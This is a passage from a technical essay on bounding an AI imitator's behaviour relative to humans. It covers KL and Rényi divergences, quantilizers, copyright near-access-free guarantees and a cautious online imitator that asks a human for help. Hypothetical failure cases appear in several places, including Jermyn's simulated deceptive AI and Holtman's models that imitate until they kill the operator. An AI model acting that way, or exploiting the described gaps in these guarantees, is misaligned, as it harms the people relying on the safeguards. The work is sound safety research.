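| 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.16 |
| 10⁻² | 1.5 × 10⁻² | 1.5 × 10⁻² | 0.36 |

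Forward and reverse KL differ completely in the top row. In the second row, a reverse KL of 0.001 is only about ten times as protective as a forward KL of 0.001. Under that reverse KL bound, the imitator could still cause A 96,000 times as often as people do.

The limit on the imitator therefore tightens only logarithmically as an event becomes rarer among humans. A rare event with imitator probability p and human probability h adds roughly p·ln(p/h) to the reverse KL, and the logarithm grows very slowly as h shrinks. With K = 1, an event that people cause with probability 10⁻³⁰ could still happen in 1.6% of the imitator's histories. The human probability would have to be about 10 to the power −434,000 to limit the imitator's probability to one in a million. The *in proportion* claim therefore fails for any fixed K. A small enough K can protect against a particular event, but keeping the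 one-in-a-billion event to ten times its human rate would require a K of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.

The value of the guarantee therefore depends on which catastrophes have a human probability of exactly zero. If people can make almost any sequence of keystrokes by accident or in a moment of madness, very few do, and only the logarithmic bound remains. If some catastrophes do have zero probability, a network with a softmax output cannot have finite reverse KL unless something else blocks those actions. Ke and colleagues prove an upper bound on reverse KL for one of their algorithms, but they assume that the expert takes every action in every situation with at least some minimum positive probability. That assumption excludes the zeros that support containment is supposed to handle.

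Reverse KL is still a natural choice where K could realistically be zero or very small, and Cohen and colleagues' 2022 theorem on online imitation also uses this direction.

### A robot that copies only the failures

The tree example is convenient because both human routes are good. Paul Christiano's Arbital essay against mimicry describes a less convenient case. A person stacks blocks successfully in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does.

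Treat fast stacking, slow stacking and failing as three outcomes, and suppose that the robot's failures look exactly human. The person never stacks slowly.

- A robot that always fails has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats.
- A robot that ever stacks slowly has infinite reverse KL, however rarely it does so.
- Both robots have infinite forward KL, because neither ever stacks fast.

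Minimising reverse KL therefore produces a robot that never does anything the person wouldn't do, but fails every time. It rules out the slow, successful stacking that the person wants.

In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen replied that an imitator will learn whatever human abilities it can, and that wanting it simply to solve the task is "just a wish for safe AGI". The first part of this reply doesn't settle the block example, because Cohen defines mimicry by forward KL, which is infinite for both robots and so cannot rank them. Other measures don't clearly favour the useful robot either. Total variation, for example, is 0.95 both for the robot that always fails and for one that fails 5% of the time and stacks slowly otherwise.

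Minimising reverse KL can produce a dangerous robot as well as a useless one, which is usually safe. Suppose clerks telephone the supplier before paying into a new bank account 95% of the time, and pay without checking the other 5%. The machine cannot telephone, but it could refuse the payment and raise an alarm, which no clerk ever does. Always paying without checking gives a reverse KL of 3.0 nats, while any chance of raising the alarm makes it infinite, so minimising it leads the machine to pay without checking. Staying inside human behaviour therefore protects only if the developer would accept every part of that behaviour that the machine might copy without the rest. It also rules out harmless new behaviour, including a request for help that a person would never have needed to make.

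Christiano concludes that nobody has a guarantee that the system "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that nobody should want one. The system's behaviour depends on how it approximates an objective it cannot meet. The limitation doesn't have to be mechanical, since a network might be too small or have too little training data. The claim that nobody has a guarantee is too strong for reverse KL in the block example, where the robot that always fails satisfies the guarantee perfectly. The claim that nobody should want one is more convincing. Christiano thinks it is sensible to fall back on maximisation, such as training the machine to score well with a human rater, but still wanted to repair imitation because of the possible problems with maximisation.

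### Meeting halfway

The proposed repair changes the human's behaviour instead of the divergence. If the person deliberately takes ten seconds to stack the blocks, the robot can copy the successes. Suppose the person now stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails the other 5%. The useful robot is now the better imitator, because a robot that matches these rates has zero divergence in both directions, while one that always fails still has a reverse KL of 3.0 nats.

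Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a game with three players, a human called Hugh, an AI called Arthur and an evaluating AI called Eva. Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and Eva guesses who produced each result. Arthur's only goal is to pass as Hugh. Hugh tries to pass as Arthur, but must always complete the task. Training succeeds if they find a way of doing the task that leaves Eva unable to tell which of them did it.

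Christiano calls the things that both Hugh and Arthur can do the intersection of their abilities, and it may be much smaller than what either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a video game example. Human players sometimes collect a star, which the machine, Arthur, cannot learn to do. Eva learns that collecting a star means the player is human, so Arthur chases stars and scores few points, even though it could have scored as well as a person. Hugh can fix this by finding out what Eva has learned and playing again without collecting stars. Christiano suggests that Hugh could also use AI assistants, for example by directing a computer-controlled character to a point on the map instead of steering it there. Researchers already do something similar informally when they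 demonstrate tasks that their current systems can manage.

An experiment with artificial teachers shows that adapting the demonstrator can work. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, trained a teacher that could see the lava in a maze and a student that could not tell lava from a safe path. An ordinary teacher took a shortcut through the maze that the student could not copy. When the researchers penalised the teacher for actions the student could not predict, it took a longer route around the maze, and the student followed. In a harder test, a teacher flying a drone learned to point the camera forward so that the student would see obstacles. The researchers could adjust their teacher automatically over many simulated attempts, whereas a human demonstrator would have to work out what to change.

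The game also handles the clerk example better than reverse KL alone does. If the task is to pay only after verifying the account, Hugh may not demonstrate unchecked payments. Hugh and Arthur might find another way to verify the account, such as looking it up in a shared register. If they can't, training stalls and the developer can see that it has failed. This safeguard works only if the task includes every important precaution, because Hugh can drop any other habit that the machine cannot copy.

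Cohen thought the scheme might be the "worst of both worlds", or at least no better than imitation. That seems too harsh about its usefulness, but the worry is reasonable for rare disasters. Suppose Arthur matches Hugh exactly except that he causes a disaster with probability 0.001, which Hugh would never do. Even if Eva recognises the disaster every time, her chance of correctly telling Arthur from Hugh rises only from 50% to 50.05%. Arthur therefore has very little incentive to avoid the disaster, and a training process that stops slightly short of perfection could leave it in place.

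Christiano gives two more reasons for confidence. Only Hugh ever tries to achieve anything in the outside world, so a carefully engineered catastrophe is less likely. Developers could also reject any action that Eva thinks Arthur probably produced. This filter could be much stronger than the training signal, because it would stop an individual disaster instead of counting it as a tiny loss in an average. But it would depend entirely on Eva recognising catastrophes that neither player had caused during training.

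## The case for bounding the likelihood ratio

A small divergence in either direction still lets an imitator do something far more often than people do, if people do it rarely enough. A likelihood-ratio bound, P(A) ≤ C·H(A) for every event A, rules this out. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known way to get such a bound. Taylor was trying to fix a problem with maximisation, not imitation. An agent that always takes the best-scoring action may find a disastrous shortcut if the score leaves out something people care about. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

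### How a quantilizer chooses

Taylor's agent, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions and a score for each action. It keeps the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution, then picks one of them at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1, it samples from the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it picks the best-scoring action with nonzero base probability.

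Suppose the base distribution is the behavior of a company's payment clerks, and the company scores each action by the percentage it saves. A fraudster posing as a supplier offers a 30% discount on invoices paid into a new account, and the scoring software counts the discount as a saving.

| Action | Score | Clerks | Quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect to the new account | 30 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
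| Pay early for a genuine discount | 2 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Pay on the due date | 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Hold for review | −1 | 0.49 | 0 |

A maximiser would redirect all of these invoices. The best-scoring tenth of the clerks' behaviour contains all their redirected payments, all their early payments and some of their on-time payments. Dividing the probability of each group within that tenth by 0.1 gives the last column. The quantilizer usually takes the genuine discount and redirects about one invoice in a hundred million.

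Quantilizing cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the proof. Actions that the quantilizer keeps whole become exactly 1/q times as likely, and actions that it drops have probability zero. The action on the boundary, here paying on the due date, keeps only part of its original probability, so its probability is multiplied by less than 1/q.

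Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Writing Q for the quantilizer's distribution, its average cost is

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ [H(a)/q]·c(a) = (1/q) × the clerks' average cost.

If the clerks' mistakes cost the company $2 per invoice on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 costs it at most $20 per invoice on average. The developer doesn't need to know which actions are costly or how large a single loss could be. The bound holds as long as the $2 includes every harm the clerks cause, even harms nobody has thought to measure.

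The bound also answers the old objection that agents settling for a good-enough result might get one by building a maximiser. MIRI points out that a quantilizer avoids this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. If people would build a dangerous maximiser one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most one time in a hundred million.

### Why unknown costs require a ratio bound

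A condition weaker than a likelihood-ratio bound isn't enough to control average costs if the costs are unknown and can be arbitrarily large. A developer might, for example, want the imitator's average cost to be at most B for every non-negative cost whose human average is at most 1.

For any event A that people sometimes cause, a cost of 1/H(A) when A happens and zero otherwise has a human average of H(A)·[1/H(A)] = 1, so it qualifies. The imitator's average is P(A)/H(A), so the developer's requirement implies P(A) ≤ B·H(A). If people never cause A, even an arbitrarily large cost on A has a human average of zero, so the requirement forces P(A) to be zero. Conversely, the quantilizer's calculation with B in place of 1/q shows that P ≤ B·H is enough to meet the requirement, so the cost guarantee and the likelihood-ratio bound are equivalent.

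An imitator with a forward KL of 0.001 can cause an event in one history out of a thousand that people cause in one out of a billion. If the event costs a billion dollars, the average loss per history is one dollar with people and a million dollars with the imitator.

The quantilizer also gets the highest average score of any agent that satisfies the bound. If no action's probability may exceed 1/q times its human probability, an agent maximizes its average score by raising the top-scoring action to its limit, then the next one, until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. Carey notes that methods which add an imitation reward to the score and then choose the single best action lack the bound's protection. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, people take any exact action with probability zero, so the possible loss from these methods is unlimited.

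The assumption that hidden costs are never negative rules out hidden benefits. Clerks who hold an invoice for review sometimes uncover a fraud, a benefit that the company's score doesn't count. The quantilizer in the example never holds an invoice, so it loses this benefit.

Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to this case. Suppose no action has a hidden benefit above b, and the clerks' hidden losses exceed their hidden benefits by at most k on average. Subtracting each action's hidden benefit from b, with losses counted as negative benefits, gives a cost that is never negative and has a human average of at most b + k. The quantilizer's average cost is then at most (b + k)/q, so its hidden losses exceed its hidden benefits by at most (b + k)/q − b on average. With k = $2, q = 0.1 and no hidden benefits, this limit is $20 per invoice. If some actions have hidden benefits of up to $100, it rises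 to $920. Carey proves that if both losses and benefits are unlimited, only an exact copy of the human has any guarantee.

### Putting a learned imitator in the human's place

A developer usually can't draw thousands of decisions from real clerks for each invoice, so a practical quantilizer would sample from a learned imitator. Its guarantee is then relative to the imitator, Q(A) ≤ P(A)/q. If the imitator satisfies P ≤ C·H, the two factors multiply:

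Q(A) ≤ (C/q)·H(A).

With C = 10 and q = 0.01, an event that people cause once in a billion times happens at most once in a million.

The result is much worse if the developer knows only that the forward KL is small. With a forward KL of 0.001, the imitator could redirect one payment in a thousand, compared with the human's one in a billion. If redirecting has the best score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 then redirects 10% of payments, a hundred million times the human rate. With q = 0.001, it redirects all of them. A reverse KL of 0.001 is safer, but still allows the quantilizer to redirect about 1% of payments at q = 0.01.

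Selection is harmful here because it acts on the imitator's errors as well as on human behaviour. An error that scores well enough to be selected becomes 1/q times as likely. A quantilizer's likelihood ratio relative to human behaviour is therefore bounded only if its imitator's is.

### Between reverse KL and the likelihood ratio

Taylor also described a family of agents that connects quantilizers to methods using reverse KL. Each agent chooses P to maximise its average score minus λ·D_α(P‖H), where λ is the weight of the penalty and D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α:

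D_α(P‖H) = ln[Σ P(x)^α·H(x)^(1−α)]/(α−1).

At order 1, the divergence is reverse KL, and the best P is proportional to H(x)·e^(s(x)/λ), where s(x) is the score. At order infinity, it is max-divergence, and the best P is a quantilizer whose q depends on λ, H and the scores. Intermediate orders give agents between these two.

Even at order infinity, a large enough gain in score can outweigh a divergence penalty. With λ = 1, suppose that redirecting scores 30 points more than anything else and people do it one time in a billion. The order-1 agent multiplies the relative weight of redirecting by e³⁰ and redirects more than 99.9% of the time. The order-infinity agent always redirects, because it gains 30 points and incurs a penalty of only ln 10⁹, or about 21 points. The protection comes from fixing q, or a maximum divergence, before looking at the scores. KL-regularised reinforcement learning,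 the usual method for language models, also relies on a penalty.

For a fixed budget, the data-processing inequality shows how much protection each order α gives. Let p = P(A), h = H(A) and D = D_α(P‖H), with α > 1.

1. Merging all outcomes into "A" and "not A" cannot increase the divergence, so p^α·h^(1−α) + (1−p)^α·(1−h)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)D).
2. The second term on the left is never negative. Dropping it leaves p^α ≤ e^((α−1)D)·h^(α−1).
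3. Taking the root of order α gives

P(A) ≤ (e^(D_α)·H(A))^((α−1)/α).

The exponent approaches 1 as α grows, and the formula becomes the likelihood-ratio bound. As α falls towards 1, the exponent approaches zero and the formula becomes uninformative, which is why reverse KL needed the separate logarithmic bound.

*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) studies inequalities of this kind for many divergences. It shows that merging outcomes in this way gives the best possible bound on a single event for f-divergences, and that earlier bounds were often looser than necessary because they were simplified too soon. For example, keeping the second term in step 1 lowers the order-2 limit in the table below from 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.1 × 10⁻⁵. The table uses the exact inequalities for an event that people cause with probability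 10⁻⁹, with each measure limited to 1 nat.

| Measure limited to 1 nat | Largest P(A) | Multiple of the human probability | How the limit changes as h shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.63 | 630 million | levels off at 0.63 |
| Reverse KL (order 1) | 0.059 | 59 million | falls like 1/ln(1/h) |
| Rényi, order 1.5 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 750,000 | falls like h^(1/3) |
| Rényi, order 2 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 41,000 | falls like h^(1/2) |
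| Rényi, order 10 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 20 | falls like h^(9/10) |
| Max-divergence | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 | falls like h |

The same numerical limit on divergence is stricter at higher Rényi orders. For example, an imitator with a reverse KL of 1 may have an infinite max-divergence. The table compares what a developer would gain from each guarantee, but not how hard each one is to achieve.

Intermediate orders are useful when the developer knows more about the costs. At order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the imitator's average cost to √(e^(D₂) · M), where M is the human average of the squared cost. This works if people's worst losses are rare enough to keep M modest. For the billion-dollar event that people cause once in a billion times, the average cost is one dollar but M is a billion, so the limit is about $52,000 when D₂ = 1. Only max-divergence keeps the imitator's average within a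 fixed multiple of one dollar.

### Allowing a small exception

A strict likelihood-ratio bound is fragile. If a network gives any probability to an action that no human would take, its max-divergence is infinite, even if that probability is 10⁻³⁰. The usable relaxation is the hockey-stick bound,

P(A) ≤ γ·H(A) + δ for every event A.

For a given γ, the smallest possible δ is the hockey-stick divergence, the sum of P(x) − γ·H(x) over the outcomes where that difference is positive. When γ = 1, this is the total variation distance.

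Liu and colleagues derive this bound from the data-processing inequality and compare it with an older result, the strong converse lemma. The lemma sets δ to the imitator's total probability of outcomes where the ratio P/H exceeds γ. The hockey-stick divergence is only the amount by which that probability exceeds γ times the human probability of the same outcomes. Suppose the clerks redirect 1% of payments, the imitator redirects 10% and γ is 5. The lemma's δ is 0.10, which limits redirecting to 5 × 1% + 10% = 15%. The hockey-stick δ is 0.10 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, which lowers the limit to 10%, the imitator's actual rate.

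A hockey-stick bound has little value until δ is very small, because ordinary training already provides one. Since (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b², the Hellinger guarantee for log-loss training implies P(A) ≤ 2·H(A) + 2·D_H². With a million trajectories and the optimistic assumptions used earlier, δ = 2·D_H² is 0.0004. Quantilizing divides the whole bound by q, so at q = 0.01 it allows events that no human would cause a probability of up to 4%.

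The allowance gives up the protection against unlimited costs. Split the imitator's probability for each outcome into a part that is at most γ·H(x) and an excess. The first parts cost at most γ times the human average in total. The excesses add up to δ, and all of that could fall on the costliest outcome, so

the imitator's average cost ≤ γ × the human average + δ × the largest possible cost.

With γ = 10, δ = 10⁻⁶ and an average human cost of $1, the imitator's average cost is at most $11 if no error can cost more than $1 million. If an error could cost $1 trillion, the bound rises to just over $1 million. The relaxation therefore works well for a payments system that caps each transfer, but poorly for harms with no plausible upper limit.

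Reverse KL also implies a hockey-stick bound, but a weak one. If the reverse KL is at most K, applying the entropy inequality to a function equal to some positive number t on A and zero elsewhere gives

P(A) ≤ [K + ln(1 + H(A)·(e^t − 1))]/t.

Liu and colleagues list this as their inequality for KL divergence. Because ln(1 + x) is at most x, the inequality implies a hockey-stick bound with δ = K/t and γ = (e^t − 1)/t. Halving δ requires doubling t, which roughly squares γ. With K = 1, reducing δ to 0.05 makes γ about 24 million, and reducing it to one in a million gives γ more than 434,000 digits. With K = 0.001 and t = 10, δ is 10⁻⁴ and γ is about 2,200, which could be useful for some events.

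### The same bound in copyright protection

Developers of language and image models face a similar problem with copyright, because a model trained on a novel may recite it. Their work on this problem is the most developed practical use of likelihood-ratio bounds on generative models. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare the model with a "safe" model that never had access to the novel. The safe model corresponds to the demonstrator. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work, its divergence from the corresponding safe model is at most k bits.

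If the divergence is max-divergence, then for any event A

P(A) ≤ 2^k·S(A),

where S is the safe model's distribution. A model within 10 bits is at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to reproduce a given passage. The safe model could do so only by chance, and the chance shrinks exponentially with the length of the passage, so a factor of 1,024 hardly matters.

Vyas and colleagues also allow KL divergence, averaged over the model's own outputs, but they then need an extra assumption. The logarithm of P/S must stay within a fraction ε of its average, except with probability δ. Under that assumption,

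P(A) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k)·S(A) + δ,

which is a hockey-stick bound. They compare the two results to the strict and approximate forms of differential privacy.

To build such a model, they divide the training data into two halves so that each copyrighted work appears in only one, and train a model on each half. For every possible output they take the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose each model outputs a different memorised text half the time, and their probabilities for all other outputs are equal. The smaller probability is zero for both texts, so the combined model never outputs either. In general, the combined model's max-divergence from each of the two models is at most −log₂(1 − T) bits, where T is the total variation between them. In this example T is 1/2, so the bound is 1 bit.

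The same construction could remove some errors from two imitators trained on separate groups of clerks. The combined imitator would be unlikely to do anything that either of them almost never does. But the bound is relative to the two imitators, not the clerks, so any error they share would remain.

A second algorithm works with any model for which the developer can compute probabilities. It draws an output, accepts it if P/S is at most 2^k for every safe model, and otherwise draws again. If it accepts a fraction v of outputs, the final max-divergence is at most k + log₂(1/v) bits, and each accepted output takes 1/v attempts on average. Setting k so that half the outputs pass makes the bound k + 1 bits and doubles the average computation. An imitation learner can't use this method directly, because a person's probabilities are unknown.

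### How the copyright guarantee fails

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026, first released in 2025), Aloni Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, uses two constructions to show that near access-free models can still enable verbatim copying.

One of them defeats the algorithm that takes the smaller of two probabilities. Suppose the training method stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Given that description as a prompt, the model trained on the work outputs it with probability 1. The other model almost always outputs something else but gives the work a tiny positive probability. The work is then the only output to which both models give positive probability, so rescaling raises its probability to 1. The theorem still holds, because the total variation between the two models is almost 1 on that prompt, which makes the permitted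 number of bits enormous. A ratio bound that varies with the situation can therefore be too loose to help where the developer needs it.

The other construction keeps k fixed and as small as one likes. Each answer leaks a little of the training data, and a user who asks enough questions can recover all of it with probability above 99%. The safe model in this proof only flips coins, so the leak isn't visible in any single answer. The guarantee covers only single responses, so it doesn't prevent harm that builds up over a whole conversation. A bound on an imitator's individual actions has the same weakness.

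*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a KL divergence budget for a whole passage. It combines a capable "risky" language model with a safe one trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, or word fragment, it picks the distribution closest to the risky model's among those whose KL divergence from the safe model's stays within an allowance. The result is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. KL divergences add up along a sequence, so if the allowances sum to K, the divergence over the whole passage is at most K. The method carries unused allowance over to later tokens, and starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like the opening of a memorised text.

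He and colleagues tested six pairs of models on passages from copyrighted novels and on requests for biographies. They looked for settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, which is the difference in copying between the risky and safe models. Anchored Decoding met this standard when it combined the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model, and 53% of its factual claims were supported, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. It ran only about 1.1 times slower than the risky model alone.

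The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Suppose the safe model gives each of the 200 tokens in a passage a probability of 5%, so it produces the whole passage with probability e^(−599). At 0.1 nats per token, the smallest allowance tested, K is 20, and the logarithmic bound for reverse KL limits the probability of verbatim copying only to about 3.5%. At 1 nat per token, the limit is about a third.

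He and colleagues also built a version that uses max-divergence. With the same K of 20, its guarantee for this passage would be e^(20−599), or less than 10⁻²⁵¹. In their tests, this version offered a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy. A likelihood-ratio bound can therefore be practical when a developer has a trusted reference model whose probabilities are available.

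### Harm, capability and cost

A likelihood-ratio bound limits harm to 1/q times the human rate, so a small q is dangerous when people sometimes do the harmful thing themselves. If clerks redirect 1% of payments and redirecting scores best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 redirects every payment. The fraction q must therefore stay well above the probability of any serious harm that could score well. A commenter on Adam Jermyn's online post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expects unsafe training data to be a bigger problem than the loss of safety from filtering. That seems right for models trained on internet text, where the "demonstrator" includes people nobody would trust with the task.

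The bound applies to every event, so it limits good ones too. If people succeed at a task with probability s, a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most s/q. To succeed reliably, it needs a q no larger than s, and the guarantee for a disaster that people cause with probability h is then no better than h/s. This guarantee is excellent if one clerk in a thousand would find the ideal solution and one in a billion would cause a disaster, because the risk of disaster can be kept to one in a million. But if people cause disasters more often than they succeed at the task, h/s is greater than 1 and the guarantee is useless.

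Jermyn reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a quantilizer with the generative model it samples from. A model that imitates a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, and also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Lowering q makes both more likely. Jermyn also worries that the most impressive samples may come from something that isn't human, such as a simulated deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. This is a more vivid example of the danger of selecting for an imitator's errors, and a bound relative to real people would exclude it. One reply to Jermyn is that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximisers, which have no comparable limit, and were never meant to make generative models safer.

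Another commenter objected that the safety guarantee depends on an upper limit to each action's hidden cost, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. An exact quantilizer over the true human distribution doesn't need such a limit, only a finite average hidden cost for human actions. The objection is correct if the imitator satisfies only a hockey-stick bound.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores, using recordings of human play. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score rewarded it for leaning forward. Agents that maximised the score exploited the flaw in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. The quantilizers did clearly better than plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task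 to meet the theorem's conditions. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

Sampling also takes a lot of computation. The simplest approximation to a quantilizer draws N = 1/q actions and takes the best. It keeps a ratio bound, because the chosen action can be in a set A only if at least one of the N draws was, which has probability at most N·P(A). But each decision then takes a hundred draws for q = 0.01 and a million for q = 10⁻⁶. Jermyn measures the benefit as log₂(1/q) bits of selection, about 7 and 20 bits in these cases, and doubts that this can compete with training a larger model. A commenter suggested training a second model on the selected outputs to avoid the repeated sampling. But training it with log loss gives only an additive guarantee relative to the quantilizer, so the likelihood-ratio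 bound is lost.

According to MIRI, Taylor's original quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent makes one choice after another. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, extended quantilizers to Markov decision processes, in which each action moves the agent among a finite set of states. Kosoy assumes an unknown penalty for time spent in each state. The developer knows only that the penalty averages at most 1 under a reference policy, such as a human's. The agent maximises its average reward minus a fixed weight times the worst penalty consistent with that knowledge.

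The worst case puts the whole penalty on the state that the agent visits most often relative to the human, just as the earlier worst case put a penalty of 1/H(A) on a single event. The expected penalty equals the largest ratio between the agent's and the human's share of time in any state, with later times counting for less. Kosoy proves that a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. That policy generally has to be randomized, and it needn't consist of the best-scoring fraction of anything, because the agent can't divide its time between states in every way.

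For the payment clerks, Kosoy's result would limit how often the system is in the state "about to pay an unverified account". It would cover a suspicious run of twenty payments only if the state included a count of recent payments to each supplier.

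## The case for underestimating every action and asking for help

Nobody knows the true probabilities of a person's actions well enough to check a learned imitator's likelihood ratio. Cohen and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem with an imitator that keeps many possible models of the person. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks the person to decide.

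The imitator also has no separate training phase. Earlier theory assumed that the learner's environment restarts. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds without restarts, as for a driver who can't replace a crashed car or a sales representative who can't start over with a client. Their imitator starts with no knowledge, lets the person make most of the early decisions, and gradually takes over.

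### How the imitator chooses an action

The developer supplies a finite or countable list of demonstrator models. Each model gives the probability of every action after any history. Each also has a positive prior weight, and the weights sum to 1. At every step the imitator does the following.

1. It multiplies each model's prior weight by the probabilities that the model gave to the actions the human actually chose, then rescales the results to sum to 1. These are the posterior weights. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence.
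2. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. These models form the top set.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives.
4. It picks an action with those probabilities. They usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, θ, it makes a query, which means that the human chooses the action.

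Suppose three models of the payment clerks remain.

| Model | Posterior weight | Pay | Hold | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With α = 0.05, model B stays in the top set because its weight is 9% of the combined weight of A and B, and model C drops out because its weight is 1% of the total. The lowest probabilities that A and B assign are 0.50 for paying, 0.40 for holding and zero for redirecting, so the imitator queries with probability 0.10. With α = 0.005, model C also stays, and the imitator pays with probability 0.30, holds with probability 0.20 and queries with probability 0.50. In both cases, the imitator never redirects a payment itself, because at least one model in the top set assigns redirecting zero probability.

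If the imitator queries the clerk and the clerk holds the invoice, the three weights become 0.922, 0.074 and 0.004. Model C then falls out of the top set even with α = 0.005, and the imitator queries less often.

A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious and increases the number of queries. It also increases the computation, because the top set can contain up to 1/α models.

### The travel agency experiment

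Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than a hundred times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the client's preferred ones.

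They set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the imitator for 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps with each of 20 random seeds. It queried the travel agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients ask for a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, so the travel agent made about 4% of the recommendations.

After 1,000 steps in one run, the models in the top set assigned probabilities from 11% to 44% to one recommendation for the second client. The imitator cautiously used the lowest, 11%, which was half what the best-supported model assigned.

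The test was easy in two respects. The true model was on the list, and the features were independent, so the computer could update half a million models by tracking just twelve features. A 2024 paper by Cohen and colleagues proposes using this imitator as the base policy for reinforcement learning, but describes the method as intractable for realistic lists of models without approximation.

### The five theorems

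All of the theorems assume realizability, so the true demonstrator must be on the list. Let w be the prior weight of the true model, and |A| the number of available actions. The theorems share one constant:

s = |A|·α⁻³·(24/w + 12).

| Theorem | Quantity | Upper limit | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected sum of θ³ over all time | s | none |
| 2 | Probability that the true model ever leaves the top set | α/w | none |
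| 3 | Expected sum, over all time, of the cubed gap between the imitator's own action probabilities and the human's, if the true model stays | s/(1 − α/w) | α < w |
| 4 | Reverse KL over t steps, if the true model stays | t^(2/3)·s^(1/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w) | α < w, fairness |
| 5 | Probability that a bad event B happens within t steps and the true model stays | falls to zero as H(B) does | fairness |

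Fairness means that an action has the same consequences whether the imitator or the human chose it, and that the human behaves the same way regardless of who made the earlier decisions. A supplier who tries to cheat only on invoices that a machine approved would violate this assumption.

The theorems are useful only together. An imitator that always queried would match the human perfectly but save no work. Theorem 1 rules out constant querying in the long run, because the infinite sum of the cubed query probabilities can be finite only if those probabilities fall towards zero.

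Theorem 2 depends on how the posterior weight of the true model changes. A query can lower that weight if other models predicted the human's action better, but the expected value of 1/weight never increases when the true demonstrator chooses the action. In the clerk example, suppose A is the true model and the imitator queries when A's weight is 0.90, so 1/weight is 1.111. It rises to 1.127 if the clerk pays and falls to 1.084 if the clerk holds. Each is equally likely, so the average is 1.106. Because 1/weight is non-negative and never increases on average, if it starts at 1/w, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. Until it does, the true model's weight is more than α, which is enough to keep it in the top set.

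This failure probability, α/w, covers the entire run of a single online imitator, however long it runs. The allowances for log-loss training, by contrast, add up from one trajectory to the next.

### Choosing α

Safety depends on setting α well below w. Koen Holtman, who commented on an early version of the work, described what happens otherwise. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ equally weighted models, and all except the true one would imitate the human until the same moment and then kill the operator. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10⁴ models, so it almost certainly excludes the true one. The models in the set then all predict the fatal action, and the imitator takes it without a query. With α = 10⁻¹¹, the top set includes all 10¹⁰ models, and the true model's different prediction forces a query.

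Cohen and colleagues suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but say they can't offer general guidance on estimating w. If a developer's estimate of w is too high, the imitator looks just as confident but has no guarantee.

### From one decision to a whole history

Let I(a) be the probability that the imitator chooses action a itself. As long as the true model is in the top set, I(a) is the minimum of several probabilities, one of which is the human's true probability H(a), so I(a) ≤ H(a).

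The action can also happen after a query, which has probability θ·H(a). Adding the two gives

P(a) = I(a) + θ·H(a) ≤ (1 + θ)·H(a).

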